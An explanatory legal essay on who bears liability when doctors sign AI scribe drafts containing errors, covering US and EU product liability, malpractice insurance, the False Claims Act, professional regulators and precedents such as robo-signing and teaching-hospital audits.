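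The case is also weaker evidence about software than some safety advice implies. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, used Juno's death as an example of the dangers of speech recognition in *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015) and again in an update (2022). But Finkbohner spent years looking for a transcriptionist who had misheard the dictation, and accounts of the trial do not attribute the error to software, even if a program produced the first draft.

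### What changes when software replaces the typist

Juno's family could rely on vicarious liability for part of its case, because the hospital was responsible for its nurse's errors and Sam Tech for its typists' errors. American law does not normally make a customer vicariously liable for an independent contractor, so the hospital was not automatically responsible for what a typist in New Delhi misheard.

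When an AI scribe drafts a note, there is no typist whose employer could be liable for the typist's negligence, but the employer of the doctor who signs it can still be liable for the doctor's. If an employed doctor carelessly signs a note that omits the patient's penicillin allergy, the practice or hospital is liable to the patient along with the doctor. Many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it.

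A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, whether or not an employee was careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court set out a widely cited version of this rule in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). A hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practise there, and adopt and enforce adequate policies. It could break the last of these duties by buying an AI scribe without testing it, giving doctors no time to check its drafts, or ignoring complaints. In the Juno case, Precyse's American employees had complained to their supervisors about the Indian transcripts, and one with more than 25 years' experience lost her job after complaining. Emails from doctors about invented examination findings would similarly count against a hospital that had done nothing about them.

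A patient's lawyer would also look for a standard that the hospital should have met. The Joint Commission suggests that hospitals have a documentation specialist check a random 1 percent of documents made with speech recognition, preferably before they reach the patient's file. This advice is not an accreditation requirement and predates AI scribes, but a hospital that checked none of its AI drafts would still have to explain why it thought the precaution was not worth taking.

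Software can also copy doses from an unsigned AI draft into a referral letter or medication list without a nurse's involvement. The next clinician then receives text that nobody has approved, in a document that looks official. A hospital can prevent this by blocking any use of a draft before it is signed. A claim that the hospital allowed unsigned drafts to be used is probably the most promising kind against an institution, because the patient does not have to prove anything about how the AI model works. The patient does have to show that a better system would have prevented the injury.

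The family's claim against the transcribers changes the most when an AI model replaces the typist. A typist who hears "eight" and writes "80" has been careless, and a court can check the page against the recording. With an AI model, the family has to show that the vendor was careless in designing, testing or monitoring it, or in warning users about its faults. One wrong dose proves little about the vendor's care, since even a well-tested model makes mistakes. The family's lawyer would need to know how often the software made that error, whether the vendor knew, and what it could have done about it.

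The vendor may not have built the part that failed, either. An AI scribe company may license its speech recognition from one firm and its language model from another, much as Precyse relied on subcontractors. Finkbohner took depositions from 47 people in eight states and flew to New Delhi, where Sam Tech refused to let him in despite court orders, so he convened the deposition on the dirt road outside. Few injured patients could pay for such an investigation, and few lawyers would risk their own money on one unless the damages were very large.

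### Software as a product in American law

In most American states, product liability is strict, so the patient would not have to prove carelessness. The patient must still prove that there was a defect and that it caused the injury. But strict liability applies to products, not services, and courts developed it for physical goods. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists a car, a water heater and a chair among its examples.

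Most American decisions have not treated computerised information as a product, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a law firm's survey that also called the debate "far from settled". Courts have since become more willing to apply product law to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims about defects in it, such as its failure to check users' ages, but did not extend this to the ideas or expressions within the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling confirms that courts are extending the use of product law from social media to AI systems. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, say courts are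 still working out what "product" and "defect" mean in such cases.

The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to an AI scribe, because customers pay for the words it produces. If a note gave the wrong dose, a patient's lawyer would claim that the software fills inaudible gaps with plausible details, so that the complaint sounds like one about design rather than information.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) suggests that a court might accept the argument that an AI scribe is a product. Two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software might also differ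 from the book if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. An AI scribe seems closer to the charts than to the encyclopedia, since a doctor uses it to perform a task rather than to learn about a subject. No public decision has yet settled whether AI scribes are products.

### What counts as a defect in a draft

Vendors sell AI scribes on the understanding that a clinician will check the drafts, so they can argue that an error in a draft is no more a defect than a spelling mistake in a rough copy. The best answer to this argument comes from a case about software for hospital orders, in which a doctor also approved something on a screen without seeing all of it.

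On 5 April 2016, a surgeon in Virginia removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted a device to monitor his blood oxygen continuously that night, and at 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in software made by Cerner. She chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. She did not know that "once" set the start time to 10:00 the next morning, a time the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

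A second screen did show the later time, but for the last of 30 orders, and she would have had to scroll through several screens to see each order's details. She approved all 30 at once, as the software allowed. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive. He had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe by himself.

Taylor's grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. In 2020 the judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. Yeary (2020), writing on a blog about drug and device law, stressed that the hospital had bought the software as a "framework", configured it, and used it for six years before the injury. The judge also thought that the grandmother's experts had suggested improvements without identifying a standard that Cerner had failed to meet. The appeal court disagreed, as Boranian (2022) explained on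 the same blog.

In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), the Fourth Circuit held by two votes to one that a jury could find two design defects in Cerner's software. The software showed one start time while using another, and it let a doctor approve many orders without reviewing them. Cerner had built both features itself, regardless of how the hospital configured the software. One expert relied on a federal usability protocol for electronic health records, and the other on an industry standard that software should caution users and help them recover from mistakes. Government certification of the software did not defeat the claim, because a patient in Virginia can also rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect.

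*Lowe* helps patients, but its authority is limited. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts even in that circuit. The court sent the case back for trial and did not find Cerner liable. The claim was for negligent product design rather than strict liability. This may help patients in other states, because it means that a claim over badly designed software need not depend on strict liability.

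The same reasoning could apply to an AI scribe that lets a doctor sign ten notes from a list without opening them. It could also apply to one that writes a specific allergy where the recording is inaudible, as a product in the audit by Fox and colleagues did. A safer design would mark the answer as unknown. In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Such alternatives seem to exist for at least some faults, since Asgari and colleagues found that different instructions greatly changed the number of major errors.

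A warning to check every draft would help the vendor, but it might not be enough to avoid liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises that a warning should not replace a safer design if the maker could reasonably have adopted one. The warning must also be specific. A doctor who reads "Review all output" would not learn that the software tends to add physical examinations to telephone consultations. If the vendor knew about that tendency and did not disclose it, the patient would have a good claim for failure to warn.

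### Whether the doctor's review breaks the chain

Even if the software was defective, the vendor can argue that the doctor who signed the note caused the injury. American law lets a later act cut off an earlier wrongdoer's liability if the act was extraordinary enough to count as a superseding cause. Ordinary carelessness that the earlier wrongdoer could have foreseen usually does not qualify.

In the Cerner case, the Fourth Circuit held that the trial judge had misstated Virginia law by requiring the grandmother to rule out other causes. A jury could find that the software was one cause of the injury even though the surgeon had approved the order. Vendors of AI scribes can easily foresee that busy doctors will skim the drafts. A vendor that advertises how much time its product saves will find it harder to argue that a quick review was extraordinary.

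The outcome would probably depend on what the doctor did with the draft. No court has yet applied these principles to an AI scribe.

| What the doctor did | Likely effect on the vendor's liability in the United States |
|---|---|
| Skimmed the draft and missed the error | The vendor probably remains liable for its share, because skimming is foreseeable |
| Noticed the error and signed anyway | The vendor has a good argument that the doctor's decision was a superseding cause |
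| Introduced the error while editing | The vendor is not liable, unless the design of the software led to the mistake |
| Read carefully, but could not have found the error | The doctor was probably not negligent, so a claim against the vendor becomes more important |

If both the doctor's practice and the vendor are liable, how much the patient can collect from each depends on the state. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the practice and 40 percent to the vendor. In some states each pays only its own share, so the patient loses $400,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. In others the patient can collect the full $1 million from the practice, which can then try to recover $400,000 from the vendor.

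### The European Union's new directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 makes software a product, whether it runs on a doctor's computer or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products, though a substantial update could bring an existing AI scribe under the new rules.

Like American strict liability, the directive does not require proof that the company was careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to some kinds of property. It also covers the loss or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes, an exception that probably applies to a clinic's own records. A patient who went into intensive care because an AI scribe omitted a penicillin allergy could claim under the directive, but a patient whose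 only harm was a breach of privacy, or insurance payments lost because of a false entry, could not.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Because patients cannot inspect the language model themselves, access to the vendor's test results and error reports may help them more than the presumptions do.

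Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake together caused the injury, the vendor owes the patient the full amount, but may be able to recover some of it from the third party under national law. A doctor who signed the draft unread would seem to be such a third party. The vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. If the vendor is based outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

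Vendors might still argue, much as in the American dispute about expression, that a wrong note is information, which is not a product according to the directive's preamble. They could cite *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the older rules, in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The comparison seems weak, because a patient would be complaining about how software performed its task rather than about the content of an article. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

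Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it still needed parliament's approval. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of the national law allows.

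The directive covers manufacturers and sellers, and does not set rules for a hospital that chose or used the software carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over such carelessness, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to claims over signed records. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision, and a court could well have treated a reviewed draft as such a case. Each country's negligence law therefore still governs claims against European hospitals and doctors.

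### Contracts between vendors and practices

Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that most AI scribe contracts require the physician to sign off on all output and include broad disclaimers of liability. Because these terms do not normally bind the patient, they mainly determine whether the vendor or the practice ultimately bears the loss.

A contract clause that requires doctors to review every draft gives the vendor a claim for breach of contract if a doctor signs one without reading it. The vendor can also use the clause in a patient's lawsuit to show that it warned the doctor. But the clause is also evidence that the vendor knew its drafts contained errors, so the patient's lawyer may want to show it to the jury.

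Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the practice paid over the previous twelve months. Melissa Lucarelli, a family physician in rural Wisconsin, said in a panel discussion that an AI scribe integrated with her records system would cost about $1,500 a month for her three-provider practice, and that she had decided to wait. Had she bought it under such a cap, her practice could have recovered at most $18,000 from the vendor. For a single doctor using a $40-a-month product, the limit would be $480.

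If her practice had paid the whole $1 million in the earlier example, it would normally be entitled to recover the vendor's 40 percent share, $400,000. If the court enforced the cap against that claim, the practice would recover $18,000 and bear the other $982,000, although the jury had assigned it only 60 percent of the responsibility.

An indemnity, which is a promise by one party to pay for claims against another, can shift the loss even if the patient sues the vendor directly. If the practice had promised to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from unreviewed notes, the vendor could pay the patient $400,000 and then demand the money from the practice. A vendor can also promise to pay for claims that its software causes. A large hospital system has a better chance of negotiating this than a practice with three providers, and it can ask for a higher cap on claims involving injured patients.

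### What insurance covers

Malpractice insurance pays for claims that a doctor was negligent in providing professional services. Carelessly approving a clinical note would usually count, whoever or whatever drafted it, unless the policy excludes claims involving AI. So the insurer, not the doctor, bears most of the loss that the contract leaves with the practice, up to the policy limit. In the United States, a common limit is $1 million per claim.

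Many malpractice policies exclude liability that the doctor has taken on by contract. In the example, the policy might cover the practice's own 60 percent share but not the $400,000 that the practice owed only because of the indemnity. A doctor who clicks "I agree" on a vendor's standard terms may therefore take on a debt that insurance doesn't cover.

Insurers' published advice is mostly about careful use. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT, warns that skipping the review of a draft could increase a physician's liability risk, and tells physicians to ask their insurer about concerns specific to AI. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, another malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that practices should have clear protocols for when to use ambient listening and how to document consent. Neither insurer's advice promises cover,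 so a practice's coverage depends on the wording of its own policy.

The vendor's insurance also matters, because a small company may have little else to pay a judgment with. Technology companies usually buy insurance for professional errors, but these policies often exclude bodily injury, since insurers expect software faults to cause financial losses. A general liability policy normally covers bodily injury, but may exclude professional services. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A vendor with both kinds of policy could therefore still be uninsured for an overdose caused by its software. Before buying the software, a hospital can ask whether the vendor's insurance specifically covers injuries to patients.

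## When a careless signature becomes a false statement or misconduct

A doctor can face penalties for false billing, a billing audit and a medical board investigation without having hurt anyone. Malpractice insurance does not usually pay the penalties, though some policies contribute a limited sum towards the cost of an audit or investigation.

In the United States, the largest financial risk of this kind comes from the False Claims Act. It is a civil statute, so it carries no prison sentence, and the government only has to prove that its case is more likely true than not. Private individuals who know about false claims can also sue in the government's name and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. In a clinic, the whistleblower might be a coder who compares notes with bills, or an IT employee who can see how quickly doctors sign.

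### What a doctor has to know

The Act applies to anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false record that is material to such a claim. The U.S. Code (2010) defines "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no proof of a specific intent to defraud. In *USA. v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit repeated that "mere negligence" and innocent mistakes do not create liability under the Act.

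The Supreme Court explained the three states of mind in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Two pharmacy chains had reported their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices, although they sold many drugs at a discount. A lower court had ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that liability under the Act depends on what the defendant actually believed when submitting the claim, whatever a reasonable person might have thought.

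The Court's definitions fit unread notes rather well. A doctor who is aware of a substantial risk that the drafts contain false entries, and avoids reading them so as not to find out, is deliberately ignorant. A doctor who is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and lets the bill go out anyway, acts with reckless disregard.

This can favor the less careful doctor. Suppose one doctor reads her first fifty drafts, deletes three invented examinations, and then stops reading because she is busy. She knows that the software can invent examinations. A colleague who has never read a draft may honestly believe that they are all accurate, which makes the case against him harder to prove. But if the hospital, in its training, and the vendor, in its instructions, both told him that the drafts contain errors, a jury may not believe that he was unaware of the risk. The Supreme Court also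 left open whether a risk so obvious that anyone should have known of it could be enough by itself.

### A foot examination that never happened

Recording an examination that never happened does not always raise the bill. Since 2021, the billing level of an ordinary American office visit has depended on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent, rather than on how many parts of the body the doctor examined. Falsely adding that the lungs were clear may therefore not change the bill. A false entry matters more if it makes the patient's problem look more serious, or if the insurer is paying for the examination itself.

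Medicare pays separately for certain foot examinations in people whose diabetes has damaged the nerves in their feet. Suppose such a patient comes in to discuss her blood sugar and keeps her shoes on. The AI scribe adds a foot examination to the draft, coding software suggests the matching code, and the doctor signs the note without reading it. The practice bills Medicare an extra $60.

The claim is false because the practice charged for a service that nobody provided. The falsehood is also material, meaning it would naturally influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court called materiality a demanding requirement in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), but billing for an examination that never took place easily meets it. The remaining question is what the doctor knew.

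Medicare will probably pay the claim before anyone checks the note. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2025) against the wound care company Vohra, Medicare generally pays claims without reviewing the medical records and relies on the provider's certification that the information is true, accurate and complete. The false note matters later, when an auditor asks for evidence and finds a foot examination described in convincing detail.

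The Act allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each violation. According to the complaint, the penalty ranged from $13,946 to $27,894 in April 2025. For one $60 foot examination, the minimum would be $180 plus $13,946, or $14,126. If the doctor had signed 200 such notes, Medicare would have lost $12,000 and the minimum would be $2,825,200. Most defendants settle for far less, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Still, amounts like these explain why few health care providers want a jury to decide what they knew.

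### An honest slip and a habit

No court has yet applied these rules to notes from an AI scribe, so the results below are inferences from the wording of the Act and the 2023 decision.

| What the doctor did | Likely position under the False Claims Act |
|---|---|
| Read the draft and overlooked the invented examination | An honest mistake; the practice has to repay the $60 |
| Signed one draft unread on a hectic day, with no reason to distrust the software | Probably negligence, which is not enough |
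| Signed unread for months after correcting similar inventions | A strong case of reckless disregard |
| Avoided opening drafts because corrections would lower the bill | Deliberate ignorance |
| Found the error after Medicare had paid, and kept the money | Liable for keeping the overpayment, even if the original claim was an honest mistake |

The last row comes from a separate federal rule, which gives a provider who identifies an overpayment 60 days to report and return it. The deadline pauses for up to 180 days during a good-faith investigation. A doctor who finds one record of a foot examination that never happened should probably look for others, since software errors tend to recur.

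An audit trail can show that a doctor habitually signed notes too quickly to have read them, but not that the doctor thought they might be wrong. To prove that, the government would want earlier corrections, complaints from nurses or coders, or an email in which the doctor jokes about the software making things up. Higher billing alone would be weak evidence, since more complete notes of care actually given can also raise billing.

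The law differs in other countries. In England, under the Fraud Act 2006, a statement can be criminal if the person who makes it knows that it *might* be untrue, but prosecutors must also prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. In Australia, a committee of fellow practitioners can find that a doctor engaged in inappropriate practice when billing Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the doctor may have to repay benefits. The committee must consider whether the doctor kept adequate and contemporaneous records, so an unread AI draft could count against a doctor who never intended fraud.

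### Enforcement so far

No False Claims Act settlement or judgment over notes from an AI scribe has become public. The closest case, against Vohra, concerns older software that also supplied wording for doctors' records. Vohra's doctors treated wounds in nursing homes across the United States, often by debridement, the removal of dead tissue. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement than for simpler methods. The government alleged that Vohra's record system offered doctors only one option, labelled "debridement", and billed every procedure as surgical.

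According to the complaint, the doctors could enter only a few details, mostly from menus. The system then added pre-programmed sentences that read like the doctors' own observations, such as "with clean surgical technique". It also assumed the doctor had removed all the dead tissue, recorded that amount, and used it to choose the billing code. The government said that without these additions the claims would have failed an audit.

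Vohra and its owner agreed in November 2025 to pay $45 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*. The company must also let an independent organisation review its claims and software for five years. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

The complaint did not describe the system as AI, and it alleged that the company designed the system to produce false records, whereas a language model might invent a foot examination by accident. Still, the government sued the people who controlled the software, not the doctors at the bedside. A vendor that knowingly tuned its AI scribe to produce notes supporting higher bills could likewise be accused of causing false claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Modernizing Medicine Agrees to Pay $45 Million to Resolve Allegations* describes a records software company that settled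 allegations, including that it caused its users to report inaccurate information.

In a different kind of federal health fraud case, Troy Health, an insurer in North Carolina, used AI and automation software to obtain patients' details and enrol them in its plans fraudulently, according to Medical Economics (2026). The company signed an agreement to avoid prosecution, the first such agreement over a health care fraud scheme that AI had made easier.

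Prosecutors have also treated approving unread results as part of a crime. In June 2026, the Justice Department charged a Texas doctor, Jason Finkelstein, over $89 million of heart tests on college athletes. CP24's *Texas doctor charged in $89M fraud case as administration pushes health-care crackdown* (2026) reports that he is accused of billing for unnecessary tests and then rubber-stamping the results as normal without reviewing them. These are allegations, and they concern the tests themselves as much as his failure to review the results.

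The law firm Proskauer advised health care providers in 2026 to audit AI-generated billing codes periodically against the underlying notes. Such an audit would catch a code that the note doesn't support, but it would miss the invented foot examination, because the code matches the note. Only the audio, the transcript or the patient could show that both are wrong. The risk of a lawsuit may be falling in one respect, since the Justice Department has encouraged prosecutors to dismiss more whistleblower suits, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

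### Countersignatures in teaching hospitals

In the 1990s, the American government pursued hospitals over notes that junior doctors had written and senior doctors had signed. Residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, gave much of the care in teaching hospitals. Medicare already paid the hospitals for part of the residents' salaries and for their supervision. A senior doctor could bill separately only for personally taking part in a patient's care. Often the only trace of that doctor in the record was a countersignature on the resident's note, which showed that he or she had approved the note but not that he or she had been present, as the bill implied.

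GAO's *Medicare* (1998), a report by the investigative office of Congress, reports that its reviewers had already failed to find adequate evidence of the senior doctor's presence in 67 percent of the claims they examined in 1971 and 49 percent in 1986. The large settlements began after the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) audited the University of Pennsylvania. Auditors took a random sample of a year's hospital admissions and checked the records for evidence that the billing doctor had been present when the resident performed the service. For a significant number of bills, they found none. Some bills also described more complex care than the patient had received.

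The university paid about $30 million in December 1995 without admitting wrongdoing, and the government extended the audits to other institutions.

| Institution | Audit resolved | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | December 1995 | $30.0 million |
| Thomas Jefferson University | August 1996 | $12.0 million |
| Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center | April 1997 | None |
| Yale University | October 1997 | None |
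| University of Virginia | November 1997 | $8.6 million |
| University of Pittsburgh | March 1998 | $17.0 million |

Institutions made all of these payments, but in a late case from the same programme, the faculty's own companies paid. Doctors at Loma Linda University in California settled for $2.2 million after 20 corporations reached an agreement with the government, according to Claims Journal's *Doctors at California University Pay $2.2M to Resolve Allegations Involving Fraudulent Billings* (2004).

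The payments were much larger than the errors the auditors had found. GAO explains that the Justice Department used the results for one year of inpatient care to estimate false claims for all doctors' services over several years. Officials at the two universities that settled first said the possible damages and penalties had influenced their decision. A hospital whose doctors sign AI drafts unread faces the same kind of extrapolation, because an auditor who finds ten invented examinations in a sample of 200 notes will assume there are thousands more.

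Medical schools objected that the government was enforcing standards it had never explained clearly. At a Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-396*), Senator Arlen Specter noted a suggestion from the House of Representatives that the audits wait for more precise standards. GAO concluded that the legal basis was sound because Medicare had long required the senior doctor to be present, even if officials had not always communicated or enforced the rule consistently. But it criticised the plan to audit every major teaching hospital. The Dartmouth audit took ten months, cost the hospital about $1.7 million by its own estimate, and found $778 in billing errors. GAO also found that the inspector general's office had exaggerated by implying that some doctors billed for days they did not work, which the audit papers did not support.

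These audits checked whether the doctor had taken part in the care, and a doctor who uses an AI scribe normally has. AI-drafted records most resemble the audited ones when the draft describes something the doctor never did. In both cases, the doctor's signature on an account the doctor didn't write is weak evidence that the service took place.

### Robo-signing

Mass signing on a larger scale came to light after the American housing crash. In many states, a lender that wanted to take back a home without a trial had to file an affidavit, a sworn written statement. In it, an employee claimed personal knowledge of the loan records and stated how much the borrower owed. A notary then certified that the employee had sworn to this in person. Some employees signed stacks of affidavits without reading them, knowing the loan records or swearing before a notary, a practice the press called robo-signing.

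Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania, signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Over 160 working hours, that would allow about 58 seconds for each, even if he did nothing else. Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for Maine homeowner Nicolle Bradbury, questioned him under oath in June 2010. Stephan acknowledged that he did not read every paragraph of the affidavits, did not check the attached records and did not sign in front of the notary.

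The Maine judge set aside the ruling against Bradbury, found that the affidavit was made in bad faith, and awarded her legal costs. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC over a false affidavit in 2006, but the practice continued. Within months of Stephan's testimony, several of the largest mortgage companies suspended foreclosures to review their paperwork.

Institutions again paid nearly all of the money. In 2012, five mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, mostly as relief for borrowers. The settlement also covered other abuses, so nobody can say how much of it was for the unread affidavits. The best-known individual conviction was that of Lorraine Brown, who ran a document company called DocX. She did something worse than sign without reading: she had employees sign other people's names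 on more than a million mortgage documents. She pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

Many of the borrowers did owe the money, but the affidavits in their cases were still false because the employees who signed them swore to knowledge they did not have. An automatic "reviewed and verified" sentence in an AI-drafted note that the signer has not read is false for the same reason, even if everything the note says about the patient is correct. This would rarely be perjury, because a medical note is not normally a sworn statement, and it would matter under the False Claims Act only if it affected payment. It could matter a good deal to a professional regulator.

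Cox had to depose Stephan to learn how he worked, but a hospital's audit trail may already contain the same information about every doctor on its staff.

### The suit against Sharp HealthCare

A California lawsuit concerns a statement that the signer should have been able to check without a transcript. Jose Saucedo visited a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025 and later read the notes of his appointment. According to his complaint, the notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented to it. He says neither happened.

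Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025 and asked to represent other patients (De Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Sharp had begun using the AI scribe Abridge that April. Saucedo alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this was untrue. He also alleges that Sharp apologised to him, acknowledged the recording, and told him the file might stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

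According to an estimate in the complaint, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The complaint seeks damages, corrected records and a court order against using the tool without proper consent. ArcaMax reports that the complaint cites a state law allowing $5,000 per violation. If a court accepted both numbers, the total would be $500 million, but no court has accepted either. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation.

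No court has found any of the allegations to be true. In June 2026, Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026) still described the suit's claims as allegations, and no ruling on the consent statements has been reported since.

Blame for the disputed sentence could depend on its source. If it came from a hospital template, the language model did not make it up, and the mistake was to record consent in advance when clinicians were supposed to ask for it each time. If the model generated it with no basis in the conversation, it is an ordinary fabrication, though one that would greatly benefit the hospital. In either case, the clinician who signed the note knew whether they had asked for consent. The sentence was probably easier to check than anything else in the note, so the signature is hard to explain if the clinician had read it.

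A recording that began before the conversation about consent would be the best evidence of whether that conversation took place. If the recording is kept for only a month, the patient has little time to discover the problem. The AMA reported a Washington State ruling that patients have no right to the audio, which could make it harder still for patients there. Hospitals that give their doctors a standard sentence about consent, as Northern Light Health does, would be safer if the software left the sentence out until the doctor confirmed it was true.

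Patients have since brought similar cases against other health systems. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* describes one filed in a federal court in California in April 2026. Two articles from November 2026 report further suits. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, and *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) covers one against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which strongly disputes the allegations. These suits are mainly about recording and what the vendor did with the audio. The Sharp case is relevant to signers because it alleges a false statement in the signed record.

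### What medical regulators expect

In California, failing to keep adequate and accurate medical records is unprofessional conduct. Knowingly signing a medical document that falsely represents the facts is also unprofessional conduct, and is the more serious accusation. A doctor who signs AI drafts without reading them could face the first charge regardless of what he or she believed about their accuracy.

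The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license American doctors. It cannot discipline anyone, but its members often follow its advice. In guidance adopted in 2024, it holds doctors responsible for their use of AI in practice and accountable for harm that results. The guidance is mostly about AI that recommends a diagnosis or treatment, but its principle that doctors cannot hand professional responsibility to software applies equally to notes.

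In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council has relied mainly on its general standards. *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, requires doctors to keep clear and accurate records and to take reasonable steps to check that the information they communicate is accurate. A doctor who read the draft and missed something could still have met that requirement, but one who did not open it is very unlikely to have done so.

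The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) is the most specific of the three. Its 2024 guidance on AI names AI scribes and makes the practitioner responsible for checking the accuracy and relevance of the records these tools produce. Ahpra also tells practitioners to obtain informed consent before recording a patient. Including relevance is useful because it covers a draft that is accurate but full of material that does not belong in the file.

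All three regulators would treat dishonesty much more severely than carelessness. British tribunals use the test that the UK Supreme Court set out in *Ivey v Genting* (2017). They first decide what the person knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. A doctor who signs an unread note in the belief that it is accurate has probably been careless. If the doctor also ticks a box saying "I have reviewed this note", he or she knows that statement is untrue, even if the note is accurate. A hospital that adds such a box to encourage reading may therefore turn a case about poor record-keeping into a potentially career-ending one about honesty.

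No medical regulator appears to have published a disciplinary decision about a doctor who signed an inaccurate AI-drafted note. The Victorian Information Commissioner, a privacy regulator in Australia, has dealt with a comparable case involving a child protection worker. The worker used ChatGPT to help draft a court report about the risks to a young child. The report described a doll as an age-appropriate toy and a sign of the parents' care, although the father had reportedly used it for sexual purposes. The error did not change the outcome for the child. In September 2024, the Commissioner found that the worker's government department had broken privacy rules on accuracy and security, and ordered it to block its child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

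## Court documents: a duty to inquire before signing

The Victorian child protection report was a court document, but a privacy regulator dealt with the error. When a lawyer files a false document, the court can punish the lawyer directly. In American federal civil cases, it does this mainly under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rules on medical records mostly require a signer to approve the text, but Rule 11 also requires the signer to check whether it is right.

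### What Rule 11 requires

At least one lawyer must sign each document in their own name, and people without a lawyer sign for themselves. Anyone who signs a document, files it or later relies on it in court certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. They also certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will after further investigation. They must base these certifications on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

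*Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas, 2010) explains that under the original 1937 rule, a signature certified that the lawyer had read the document and believed there were good grounds for it. A 1983 amendment added a duty of reasonable inquiry, and the current text no longer mentions reading. A lawyer can hardly inquire into a document without reading it, but a lawyer who reads an invented citation and never looks it up has still broken the rule.

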